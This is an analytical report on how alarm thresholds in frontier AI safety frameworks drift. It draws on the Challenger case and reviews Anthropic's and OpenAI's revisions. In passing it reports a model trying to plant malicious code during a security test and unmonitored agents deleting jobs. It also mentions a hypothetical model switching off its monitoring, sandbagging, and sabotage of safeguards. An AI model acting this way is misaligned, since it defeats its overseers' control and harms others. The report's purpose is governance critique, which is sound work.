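# Rules meant to keep AI alarm thresholds from drifting, 2023–2026

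## How alarm thresholds drift and what could stop them

An alarm threshold is a stated level of ability, behaviour or harm at which someone must report, review, add safeguards or stop. Since 2023 companies and governments have written many such thresholds for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. A threshold drifts when people gradually raise it, loosen it or make it meaningless without new evidence that the risk is lower. This can happen without anyone deciding to take a bigger risk. Thresholds have drifted in older industries too, and the American space shuttle programme left the fullest record of it.

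AI developers publish their thresholds in safety frameworks, policies that describe how they assess severe risks and what they do when a model reaches a threshold. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine contain capability thresholds, which are based on what a model can do. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's biology threshold when it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Nine of the twelve policies set conditions for holding back a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. Developers test whether a model has reached a threshold, and many publish the results with the model in a system card, a document on its tests and safeguards.

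Lawmakers have also based thresholds on training compute, the total number of arithmetic steps used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists two such thresholds. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP, and the US Executive Order 14110 set its reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, and the figure leaves little room for dispute, but it is only a proxy for danger. Capability thresholds measure danger more directly but require far more judgement, since someone has to choose the tests and decide how much help counts as "meaningful".

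### The Challenger launch

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalization of deviance" for when an organisation comes to accept departures from its own standards because nothing bad has followed. She studied the case of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after a joint in one of its solid rocket boosters failed. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas, the second as a backup to the first.

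The original standard was no damage. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings, according to the 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, gas eroded one of them by 0.053 inches. The shuttle returned safely, and the review before the next flight did not cover the damage. After further erosion in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches, and cited a laboratory test in which a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed. NASA kept flying on that margin of about five per cent. In January 1985, on the coldest launch so far, gas blew past primary rings, and Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable". That April a primary ring lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum, and never sealed,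 though the backup ring held. NASA blamed the leak check, raised its pressure and kept flying.

Before Challenger's last launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the temperature at liftoff was 36°F (Columbia Magazine, *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*).

Each review had started from the damage accepted at the previous one. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, called this "a kind of Russian roulette" because each time the shuttle flew with erosion and nothing happened, the next flight looked safer. Safe flights are weak evidence when disasters are rare. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster before Challenger's last launch. If every flight had carried a 4 per cent chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been about 38 per cent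 (0.96²⁴ ≈ 0.38).

Vaughan went to the archives expecting to find managers who had knowingly gambled, but found that they had followed NASA's procedures. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her as writing that "No one was playing 'Russian roulette'"; engineering analysis and successful missions had convinced everyone that it was safe to fly. Her *System Effects* describes how the warnings looked at the time. Some were mixed, because a flight with less damage followed a bad one and the engineers thought they had fixed the fault. Some were weak, because the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur. Others came so often that they became routine, and engineers took the pattern as a sign that the machine was working as predicted. She also describes "structural secrecy", the way an organisation's structure hides the seriousness of a problem from the people who oversee it. Senior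 reviewers at NASA relied on the project engineers' analysis, and an 18-page briefing on the cold-weather damage reached headquarters as a one-page chart that left out temperature.

The disagreement affects the choice of remedy. Replacing the managers makes sense if they gambled, but if they followed the rules at every step, the rules need some protection against slow change. Later events support Vaughan. The managers responsible moved to other posts or retired early and NASA revised its procedures, but in 2003 it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after years of accepting strikes by foam debris. Some of the reforms had weakened by then. Safety offices still got their funding from the activities they oversaw, and budget cuts had reduced their staff.

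### Habituation and honest revision

Habituation is a weakening response to a warning that keeps recurring without visible harm. A nurse who no longer looks up at a monitor that beeps all night has habituated, even though nobody has changed the alarm's settings. Normalization of deviance requires meetings, analyses and signatures. Vaughan's routine signals involve both processes, but her two shuttle cases show that they can also occur separately. Engineers wrote many memos about the O-rings. There was no similar record for the foam, because NASA had classed damage to the shuttle's tiles as a maintenance matter from the start. Training staff to stay alert might have helped with the foam, but it would have done little for the O-rings because the people closest to that problem were already alert.

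Not every loosened threshold is drift. A developer might set an alarm at a certain score on a written biology exam, then learn from laboratory trials that models with that score give novices no practical help. Raising the threshold would then correct an error. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) suggest a partial way to tell learning from normalization. Over many revisions, changes due to learning should follow new safety information, while changes due to normalization should follow competitive events.

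The shuttle record shows why that check is only partial. NASA had genuine new safety information too. After hot-gas tests, it raised its figure for the damage a ring could demonstrably survive from 0.095 to 0.125 inches. But the tests did not explain why the rings were eroding or how cold affected them. A useful question about any revision is therefore whether the new evidence bears on the danger the threshold was meant to catch.

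### The idea applied to AI

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's term to AI products in a 2025 essay, which the software developer and blogger Willison (2025) quoted and endorsed. Both worry about prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text a model will read so that the model follows them. Rehberger argues that vendors let unreliable model output trigger consequential actions, find that it mostly goes well, and then skip human oversight, mistaking the absence of a successful attack for security. Willison doubts that anyone will care until an attack does enough economic harm to make headlines. The vendors' faulty inference is the one Feynman described, although it concerns everyday product security rather than thresholds for biological weapons.

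Barkett and colleagues extend the argument to frontier developers and their safety frameworks. They see four pressures: competition to ship, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy and weakening independent oversight. They concede that the evidence fits both organisations that are learning and those that are drifting, and that the full record of a drift exists only after the disaster. They also grant that AI developers know far more about these dangers than NASA did, but doubt that awareness is enough while the pressures remain.

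In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared twelve pairs of successive framework versions from seven developers. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 per cent) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The same revisions added 173 new commitments, so these 230 make up just under half of all the changes. Where a developer published its own account of a revision, readers could not properly identify 64 per cent of the changes from it (30 per cent if vague mentions count as disclosure). The share was higher for weakenings (70 per cent) than for strengthenings (52 per cent). Zhu points out that structural secrecy would explain gaps in such an account, but not why the gaps favour the developer.

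The study relied on language models for much of the coding and had no second human coder. It also does not sort changes by motive, so a justified correction and a concession to a rival both count as weakening.

### Four routes of drift

An AI alarm threshold can drift in at least four ways. The categories and the invented examples are this report's own, while the shuttle parallels come from the commission's record.

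The simplest way to move an alarm threshold is to rewrite the rule. For example, a developer might promise to withhold any model that helps a biology student make a known pathogen. After a rival releases a stronger model, the developer might narrow the promise to models that help "substantially" and are "likely" to cause a catastrophe. The alarm would then sound later, even though no test result had changed. NASA similarly waived its requirement that critical systems have a backup when it accepted that the second O-ring might not work as one. It did so less than a week before the next launch.

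A threshold can also drift when its wording stays the same but the test, or the interpretation of its result, changes. Suppose the alarm sounds when a model solves half of 100 hacking tasks, and a new model solves 56. The evaluators decide that 17 of the tasks it solved were too easy and drop them. The model's score is now 39 out of 83, or 47 per cent, so the alarm does not sound. There may be a decent argument for each deletion. On the eve of the Challenger launch, managers looked only at the temperatures of flights on which heat had affected the O-rings, and saw no pattern. The full record showed trouble on three of twenty flights at 66°F or above, and on all four at 63°F or below.

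A moving point of comparison loosens a threshold more gradually. Suppose a developer investigates only if a model gives dangerous answers at least five percentage points more often than the model before it. If four generations in a row each add four points, the rate climbs from 10 to 26 per cent without an investigation. NASA's reviewers made a similar comparison when they accepted erosion as "within the data base" of earlier flights. The comparison can also be with a competitor. Under a marginal-risk clause, a developer judges its own risk by what it adds to the risk competitors already create, so two companies can each cite the other's model as the reason their own adds little. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes a related pressure, in which one company's adoption of weaker or less verifiable triggers gives its rivals a reason to match them.

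Finally, the alarm may sound on time but prompt a weaker response each time. For example, a company might have to pause training whenever a model tries to switch off its monitoring. The first attempt might lead to a three-week halt and a board meeting. By the fifth, a manager might sign a form the same afternoon and let training continue. In July 1985, NASA placed a formal constraint on shuttle launches because of the O-rings. The manager who imposed it then waived it for every flight, six times in a row, and Thiokol's witnesses testified that they had not known it existed.

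Only a rewritten rule leaves its mark in the text of a safety framework. Counts like Zhu's will miss most of the other three.

### Five questions for judging a provision

Barkett and colleagues doubt that new rules alone can stop normalization, because it happens through the actions of people who follow rules. Their objection is stronger against rules that merely add another review than against rules that govern how a threshold may change and who may see the results. This report also offers five questions of its own to help tell the two kinds of rule apart.

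1. Is the trigger fixed in advance? A developer that writes down the threshold, the test and the passing score before it sees a result has less room to reinterpret that result.
2. Who can change the trigger, and with what notice? A change that needs outside consent, or a public explanation before it takes effect, is harder to make in the week of a launch.
3. Who outside the developer sees the evidence? An external reviewer is a person or organisation outside the developer that examines its evidence and gives its own judgement. The Presidential Commission found that those who decided to launch Challenger did not know the recent history of the O-rings, and its chapter on safety staff adds that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference the night before. Independence is not enough by itself: NASA's external safety panel had it, as Vaughan notes, but inspected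 too seldom.
4. What must follow a crossing? A duty to stop until someone shows that the model is safe puts the burden of proof on those who want to proceed. A duty to "consider" the matter leaves room for a routine waiver.
5. Does a comparable record survive? A system card describes one model at one time. To notice four small steps in the same direction, a reviewer needs a longitudinal baseline, a series of results from the same or comparable tests on successive models.

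### Main provisions, 2023–2026

The dates of the later framework versions follow Anterola and colleagues.

- September 2023: Anthropic publishes the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy.
- October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, with its compute-based reporting duty.
- November 2023: Britain and the United States announce government institutes to test advanced models.
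- December 2023: OpenAI publishes a trial version of its Preparedness Framework.
- May 2024: Sixteen companies agree at the AI Seoul Summit to publish safety frameworks. Google DeepMind issues its first.
- August 2024: The EU AI Act enters into force. Among much else, it requires providers to report "serious incidents", a category of event set out in the law.
- January 2025: President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
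- April 2025: OpenAI issues version 2 of its framework.
- July 2025: The European Commission publishes a code of practice for general-purpose models, shortly before the Act's duties for them begin to apply in August.
- September 2025: Google DeepMind issues version 3.0 of its framework. California's governor signs SB 53, which requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state.
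- January 2026: SB 53 takes effect.
- February 2026: Anthropic issues version 3.0 of its policy and commits itself to Risk Reports, periodic published assessments of the overall risk from its models.

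## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and its revisions

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls its safety framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. It published version 1.0 in September 2023 and issued eight further versions by July 2026. The latest, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026), took effect on 8 July. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) found nothing newer than the August Risk Report on the company's policy page in mid-November. No other framework has a longer history. Anthropic also gives reasons for most of its changes, so readers can ask whether each one corrected an error or let a threshold drift.

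### The original if-then design

Anthropic built the first version on if-then commitments, which the blogger Zvi (2026) describes in *Anthropic Risk Report* as agreeing in advance that if X happens, the company will do Y. In this case, Anthropic would halt if a model was capable of causing catastrophic harm. Anthropic still described the policy in the summary of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" such models until it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

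Supporting rules left little room for argument about when a model had become dangerous, though Anthropic had written them all itself and could rewrite them. It named its tests in advance and promised to run them every three months. It aimed to include a safety margin, so that a model would trigger the alarm while still about a sixfold scale-up short of the dangerous ability. It also grouped models and safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and promised to define the tests for the next level by the time it built models at the current one.

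### Late tests and a longer interval

After a year, the company reviewed how well it had kept to the policy. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) lists four shortfalls:

- It finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy with other tests, without amending the policy.
- It left basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting the model reason step by step, out of some tests.
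- It had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold margin.

Anthropic judged that each shortfall posed minimal risk. In version 2.0, which took effect in October 2024, it rewrote the rule in three of the four cases, and for the missing techniques it began tracking the gaps.

Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. It explained that the short deadline had led to rushed testing and that taking three extra days had improved the results. A rushed test can miss a dangerous ability, but the deadline existed to catch models that improve quickly between tests, and the quality of rushed work is not evidence of how quickly models improve. A two-week grace period would have covered the three-day overrun, so the correction went much further than the evidence supported. The change also resembles the shuttle reviews, in which NASA missed its own standard,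 saw no harm and relaxed it.

Anthropic replaced the sixfold margin with "informal estimates" of how models would perform after further scaling. Its reason, probably correct, was that nobody could yet predict the right margin with confidence. But uncertainty about the distance to a threshold is at least as good a reason to widen the margin as to drop the number.

Version 2.0 also changed what happened when a model showed signs of autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly the ability to copy itself, obtain resources and keep running without human help. Such signs would previously have triggered stricter safeguards, but they now counted as a "checkpoint" that led only to more testing and faster preparation of safeguards. Anthropic explained that it had set the original threshold while it was still learning about the threats, and no longer believed that abilities at that level called for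 the ASL-3 safeguards. At the same time, it added a new threshold for models that significantly advance AI development. The change to the replication threshold could be a reasonable correction of an early guess, but it could also be drift, because Anthropic weakened the response and cited a change of view rather than a finding.

In the most far-reaching change, Anthropic stopped relying on prespecified tests and instead required an overall case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It argued that fixed tests can miss new dangers or trigger too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the Board of Directors to approve each one beforehand. Both arguments are sound, and the new rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed. However, outsiders can no longer know in advance which result would count as crossing a threshold.

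An overall case can involve a lot of judgement. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its models could not easily automate the work of its entry-level researchers. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because its models had already reached the ceiling of most of the tests. Replacing fixed tests therefore corrected a real fault in the policy, but it also created a way for the thresholds to drift.

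### Two changes in the spring of 2025

In version 2.1, dated 31 March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the next level's tests in advance. It reasoned that thresholds do not fall naturally into levels, so it made more sense to reconsider the whole list whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The point about levels is fair, since a model might be dangerous in biology and harmless elsewhere. Version 2.1 also added a threshold for models that help moderately resourced state weapons programmes.

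The timing of the change is harder to defend, and on balance the change looks like drift. Anthropic released its first models with ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, so the old promise would have required tests for level 4 within about two months. Anthropic would also have had to set the next alarm threshold before it knew how its next models would score. Under the new promise, it reconsiders its thresholds when it upgrades its safeguards, which is likely to be when a model has reached a threshold or come close to one.

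Version 2.2 followed on 14 May and narrowed the list of attackers from whom Anthropic had to protect its model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The ASL-3 security standard had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and it now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state.

Anthropic explained that the biological threat it had in mind involved many people having access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak (a way of tricking a model past its safeguards) than from theft. It said the few employees able to steal a model would hardly change that risk. For the threshold on AI research, the threat was sabotage by the AI system inside the company, which doesn't require theft.

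This reason bears directly on the danger, so the change looks like a correction in substance. But Anthropic made it in the month when the standard first applied to a released model, when a narrower duty was most convenient. The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) recounts that by August 2026 the company was also stating that no frontier developer could stop sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers. That claim is about feasibility, whereas in 2025 Anthropic argued that such protection was unnecessary.

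### Version 3.0 drops the commitment to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the entire policy. It presented the new version as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent (Anthropic, 2026). The new version also ended the commitment to stop whenever safeguards fell short.

The stated reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research, which could leave the world less safe. In the policy's introduction, Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

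Version 3.0 and later versions of the policy separate what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, when a model could replace the rare experts needed to create a new kind of biological weapon, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more uses. It recommends that the industry go further and make a strong case that even well-resourced attackers could not misuse or steal the model. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following such recommendations alone.

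Part of the old commitment survives in an appendix on competitors. It applies to "highly capable" models, those that cross the company's threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic will delay development and deployment in two situations:

- It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained before it proceeds, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
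- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind. It must then match or exceed their overall safety.

If a competitor introduces a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay. It has no duty to delay in a close race where even one rival has weak safeguards. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. The original policy required the company to wait when it was unsure about safety, but under the new one it may go ahead when it is unsure about its competitors.

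Barkett and colleagues expect learning to follow new safety information and normalization to follow competitive events. By that test, version 3.0 counts as normalization, because Anthropic's stated reason for it is competition, not evidence of lower risk. Anthropic could answer that competitors' behaviour is safety information, since the danger to the world depends on all developers together. Even so, the change did not correct a threshold that had been set too low. Anthropic openly gave up a commitment it no longer thought wise to keep alone, whereas drift is usually gradual or hidden.

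### Four more revisions in 2026

Anthropic revised the new policy four times in the next four and a half months. In version 3.1, the company clarified that it could still pause even where the appendix did not require a pause. Version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, to request outside review of the company's Risk Reports.

Version 3.3 (May 2026) changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons from models that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. With such a model, a well-funded team could do without one of the few hundred leading specialists it would otherwise need. Anthropic wrote in the changelog that the new wording better tracks "the threat model of concern".

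One argument for this change is that if the shortage of specialists is what prevents such weapons, a model that speeds up a team but cannot replace the specialist may leave the main barrier in place. Zvi accepts this as a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring other ways a model could help. The company's August report makes that worry concrete. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic wrote that its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. Of all the revisions, this one comes closest to simple threshold drift, because the company narrowed the threshold less than three months before it acknowledged that its models might have met the old wording.

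Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose the existence of every redaction in a public Risk Report, which the company says it had already done in its previous one. It also loosened the rule on internal access. Anthropic is now required to share the complete text with only 200 employees, rather than all staff with regular clearance, and the rest get a version with minimal redactions. The company cited its growth and the sensitivity of some material. Those are ordinary reasons for secrecy, but the change leaves fewer insiders able to notice when a public statement is more reassuring than the evidence behind it. Version 3.4 also revised the automated-research threshold.

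### Provisions that make drift harder

The policy also contains rules that work against drift. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect and record the differences in a changelog. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose changes, and the Board approves them after consulting the Trust. These rules prevent a manager from quietly changing a threshold just before a release. They do not require advance public notice or the consent of anyone who could refuse without regard to the company's interests. Anthropic could adopt a new threshold and release a model under it on the same day.

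The changelog is also least informative about the most important revisions. As of May 2026, Anthropic's policy page offered redlines, which mark each deletion and insertion, for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for the large rewrites, 2.0 and 3.0. The changelog explains version 2.0 at length, but its entry for version 3.0 is only two sentences and a link to the company's announcement. A redline of a complete rewrite would be hard to read, but Anthropic could provide a readable table of old promises and their replacements.

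Version 3.0 introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic does not treat these goals as hard commitments, but it pledges to "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because the company has failed to reach it. This rule directly addresses drift, although "strive" and "simply" leave room for exceptions.

The early record is good, but it does not test the pledge. In April 2026 Anthropic said it had launched ambitious security research projects and written an internal report on how data retention could improve its safeguards, and it retired both goals as met. It retired another in October. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves that goal's February wording, in which the company aimed, by 1 January 2027, to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which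 pays outsiders to find them. The company had only "moderate confidence" of success. It built an automated system, compared it with bounties run between April and September, and declared the goal met on 6 October.

Because the old text and date remain public, readers can check that Anthropic did not shrink the goal before declaring it met, though the company itself judged whether it had met the goal. The pledge will matter more when Anthropic misses a goal. One goal it could miss is a framework on the pace of AI development, which it plans to produce by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

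The other new instrument is the Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months to cover its publicly deployed models and some that it uses only internally. For each kind of catastrophic risk, the company sets out its evidence and safeguards, estimates the remaining risk, and explains whether the benefits justify it. It must acknowledge significant risk in absolute terms even when competitors' models make its own contribution look small. If such a comparison plays a major part in a decision to proceed, the Board and the Trust must both approve the report. These rules guard against two companies each citing the other's model as an excuse to proceed.

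Each Risk Report also serves as a baseline for the next. Anthropic must either keep to the practices it described or report noteworthy changes and deviations, including temporary ones, and discuss how they affect the overall risk. It must also list changes to the Roadmap and any goals it missed. If NASA's managers had been under a similar duty, they would have had to compare O-ring damage with the original expectation of no damage at each review, as well as with the previous flight. The policy also gives staff a way to report noncompliance and provides for outside review in some circumstances.

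### The classifier gap and the changed ratings

The August 2026 report described a gap in Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards that was a hard test of the duty to report deviations. A central part of those safeguards is a set of classifiers, separate AI models that screen conversations to block help with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers.

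According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less skilled attackers that the policy covers. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so no reviewer saw the traffic that the classifiers would have flagged.

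Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 examine every message people had sent in that period. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the test transcripts chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company thinks the gap is very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. But since discovering the gap, it also thinks similar undetected failures are more likely than it had believed.

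The gap differed from habituation because the system never recorded a warning for anyone to get used to. The disclosure counts in the policy's favour, since outsiders had little chance of discovering the problem. Zvi, who had been sceptical of Risk Reports, changed his mind because Anthropic revealed so much that it could have withheld. Anthropic also corrected its February report, which had rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as very low, and changed the rating to low.

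Still, the duty depends on someone noticing a deviation. Anthropic published its February report while the gap was open, and had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk. Comparing practice with an earlier description cannot reveal what the description left out. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a similar case in which unmonitored AI agents were running on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Staff learned of them only because one agent deleted a large number of jobs.

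Disclosure can also be slow. Anthropic closed the gap in April, and the public learned of it on 14 August. The policy allowed this delay because it lets the company wait until the next Risk Report to disclose deviations. Its rules for faster updates concern new models and do not mention failed safeguards. A disclosed failure also does not automatically lead to a halt or an outside investigation.

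Anthropic also raised its rating for misalignment, the risk that a model pursues harmful aims of its own, from very low to low, citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. In the most serious, Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute in late July. The report covered events only up to 15 July, so Anthropic could have left this incident for the next report. The company wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low", but that it had raised the rating because of uncertainty.

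Anthropic took a warning seriously although its formal analysis gave it a reason to dismiss it, which is the opposite of drift. The company had a Claude model review the draft with access to internal messages, and the model reported that senior staff had argued on both sides of the decision. The ratings have little practical effect, since moving from "very low" to "low" triggers no new safeguard under the policy. But readers can compare them from one report to the next, provided that Anthropic keeps the meaning of the words constant.

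### The debate over the broken commitment

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published on the day of the rewrite, Anthropic employee Holden Karnofsky (2026) defended the move away from "hard commitments". He argues that triggers with severe consequences discouraged the company from declaring that a model had reached them. If crossing a threshold might force a company to stop while its rivals carry on, its staff have a strong reason to read ambiguous evidence as falling short. A rule with milder consequences might then produce more honest assessments.

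Some evidence fits this argument. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for AI research, but admitted that the judgement was "more subjective than we would like". In November 2026, under the milder rules, it declared its revised automated-research threshold met, based on expected progress. This is a single case, and the models had improved greatly in between.

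The biology threshold fits poorly with Karnofsky's argument. Crossing it would have committed Anthropic mainly to extending existing protections to more uses and advising policymakers, which is far less burdensome than a halt, yet the company still narrowed the definition. Another remedy for the bias he describes is to let someone outside the company make the decision if the company cannot be trusted to declare a crossing that would hurt it. Anthropic instead reduced the consequences of declaring a crossing and continued to make the decision itself.

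Critics say Anthropic broke its promise. Karnofsky replies that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. But he admits that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself. His reply addresses the charge of a broken promise better than it addresses the practical objection. An if-then commitment is valuable because it holds when keeping it becomes difficult, and Anthropic withdrew this one before the situation it feared had occurred.

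Zvi accepts that rules can change, because a company that could never relax a rule would never dare to write a strict one. But he wants a much higher bar for changes, especially when a release is pending, and thinks a developer should honour a threshold even when it believes the alarm is false. He expects Anthropic and its rivals to instead rewrite or ignore any threshold that a model crosses in a seemingly harmless way. He also expects them to act on obvious dangers that the rules don't cover, and thinks both Anthropic and OpenAI have made good release decisions so far.

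Researchers at the institute GovAI give the rewrite a mixed review in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They prefer honesty about constraints to commitments that a company will not keep. They value the Roadmap and Risk Reports but point out that both still depend largely on self-reporting, and they fear that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They conclude that whether it does more good than harm depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how others respond. The August report supports their hopes, since Anthropic used this new kind of report to disclose its own failures, but the narrowed biology threshold supports their concerns.

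Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models in late November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes the company's recent steps as voluntary. He favours slowing AI development but still considers stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable". The company has shown that it can hold back a product without the old commitment, but version 1.0 would also have required it to stop training dangerous models and to wait until its safeguards were adequate.

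## Thresholds and adjustment clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause, citing competitors that might continue without strong safeguards. OpenAI already had a rule for that situation in version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which it published on 15 April 2025 and has been rewriting since August 2026. The latest version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is 3.1, published on 17 April 2026.

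### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's framework covers severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing danger, while one at the Critical threshold could create a new kind of danger "with no ready precedent".

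| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
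| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

OpenAI may release a High model only if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model also needs such safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. Until the company has specified what would meet a Critical standard, it must "halt further development".

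The fixed dates in the table protect against one kind of drift. A model that gives novices far more help than the tools of 2021 counts as High even if its predecessor and every rival model give just as much.

OpenAI has more discretion in deciding whether a model has reached a threshold. It runs automated tests with passing scores set in advance, but these scores only indicate that a model may have reached one. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, weighs the scores with other evidence and can choose to consult outside experts. It then makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can accept or reject. A committee of the board oversees the decision.

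The phrase "sufficiently minimize" also has no number attached. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises version 2's clearer structure but objects that its safeguards sections don't specify a required level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment".

### What OpenAI added and removed

OpenAI (2023) called the first version, a beta from December of that year, a "living document". Version 2 made these main changes:

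- It removed persuasion from the framework.
- It moved nuclear and radiological risks to a new list of "Research Categories", which OpenAI studies but does not test against High and Critical thresholds.
- It split the old category of model autonomy. Self-improvement kept its thresholds, while long-range autonomy and autonomous replication became Research Categories.
- It added two Research Categories for models that undermine oversight: "sandbagging", or deliberately doing badly on safety tests, and sabotaging safeguards.
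- It dropped the "low" and "medium" levels, which OpenAI said had played no part in its actual work.
- It introduced the clause on competitors.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. The company now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

The change to persuasion drew the most attention. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported it under a headline about mass manipulation and disinformation. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its criteria and needed society-wide solutions. It kept its ban on using its products for political manipulation and continued to investigate misuse. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi replies that the need for social remedies does not excuse the developer. He points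 to the old Critical threshold, which described a model able to persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests, and such a model could plausibly cause severe harm.

OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework without reporting new evidence that persuasive models were safe, so the removal looks more like drift than correction. The nuclear change has a better explanation, since much of the relevant knowledge is classified and OpenAI cannot study the risk properly alone. But requiring risks to be measurable removes alarm thresholds for the dangers that are hardest to test.

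In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with new laws in California and the EU. The document lists harmful manipulation and loss of control among its risk tiers, beside cyberattacks and weapons. When OpenAI announced it, the company said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI therefore has two lists of severe risks, and the one it wrote for regulators includes manipulation, which it had dropped from the Preparedness Framework.

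### Google DeepMind's critical capability levels

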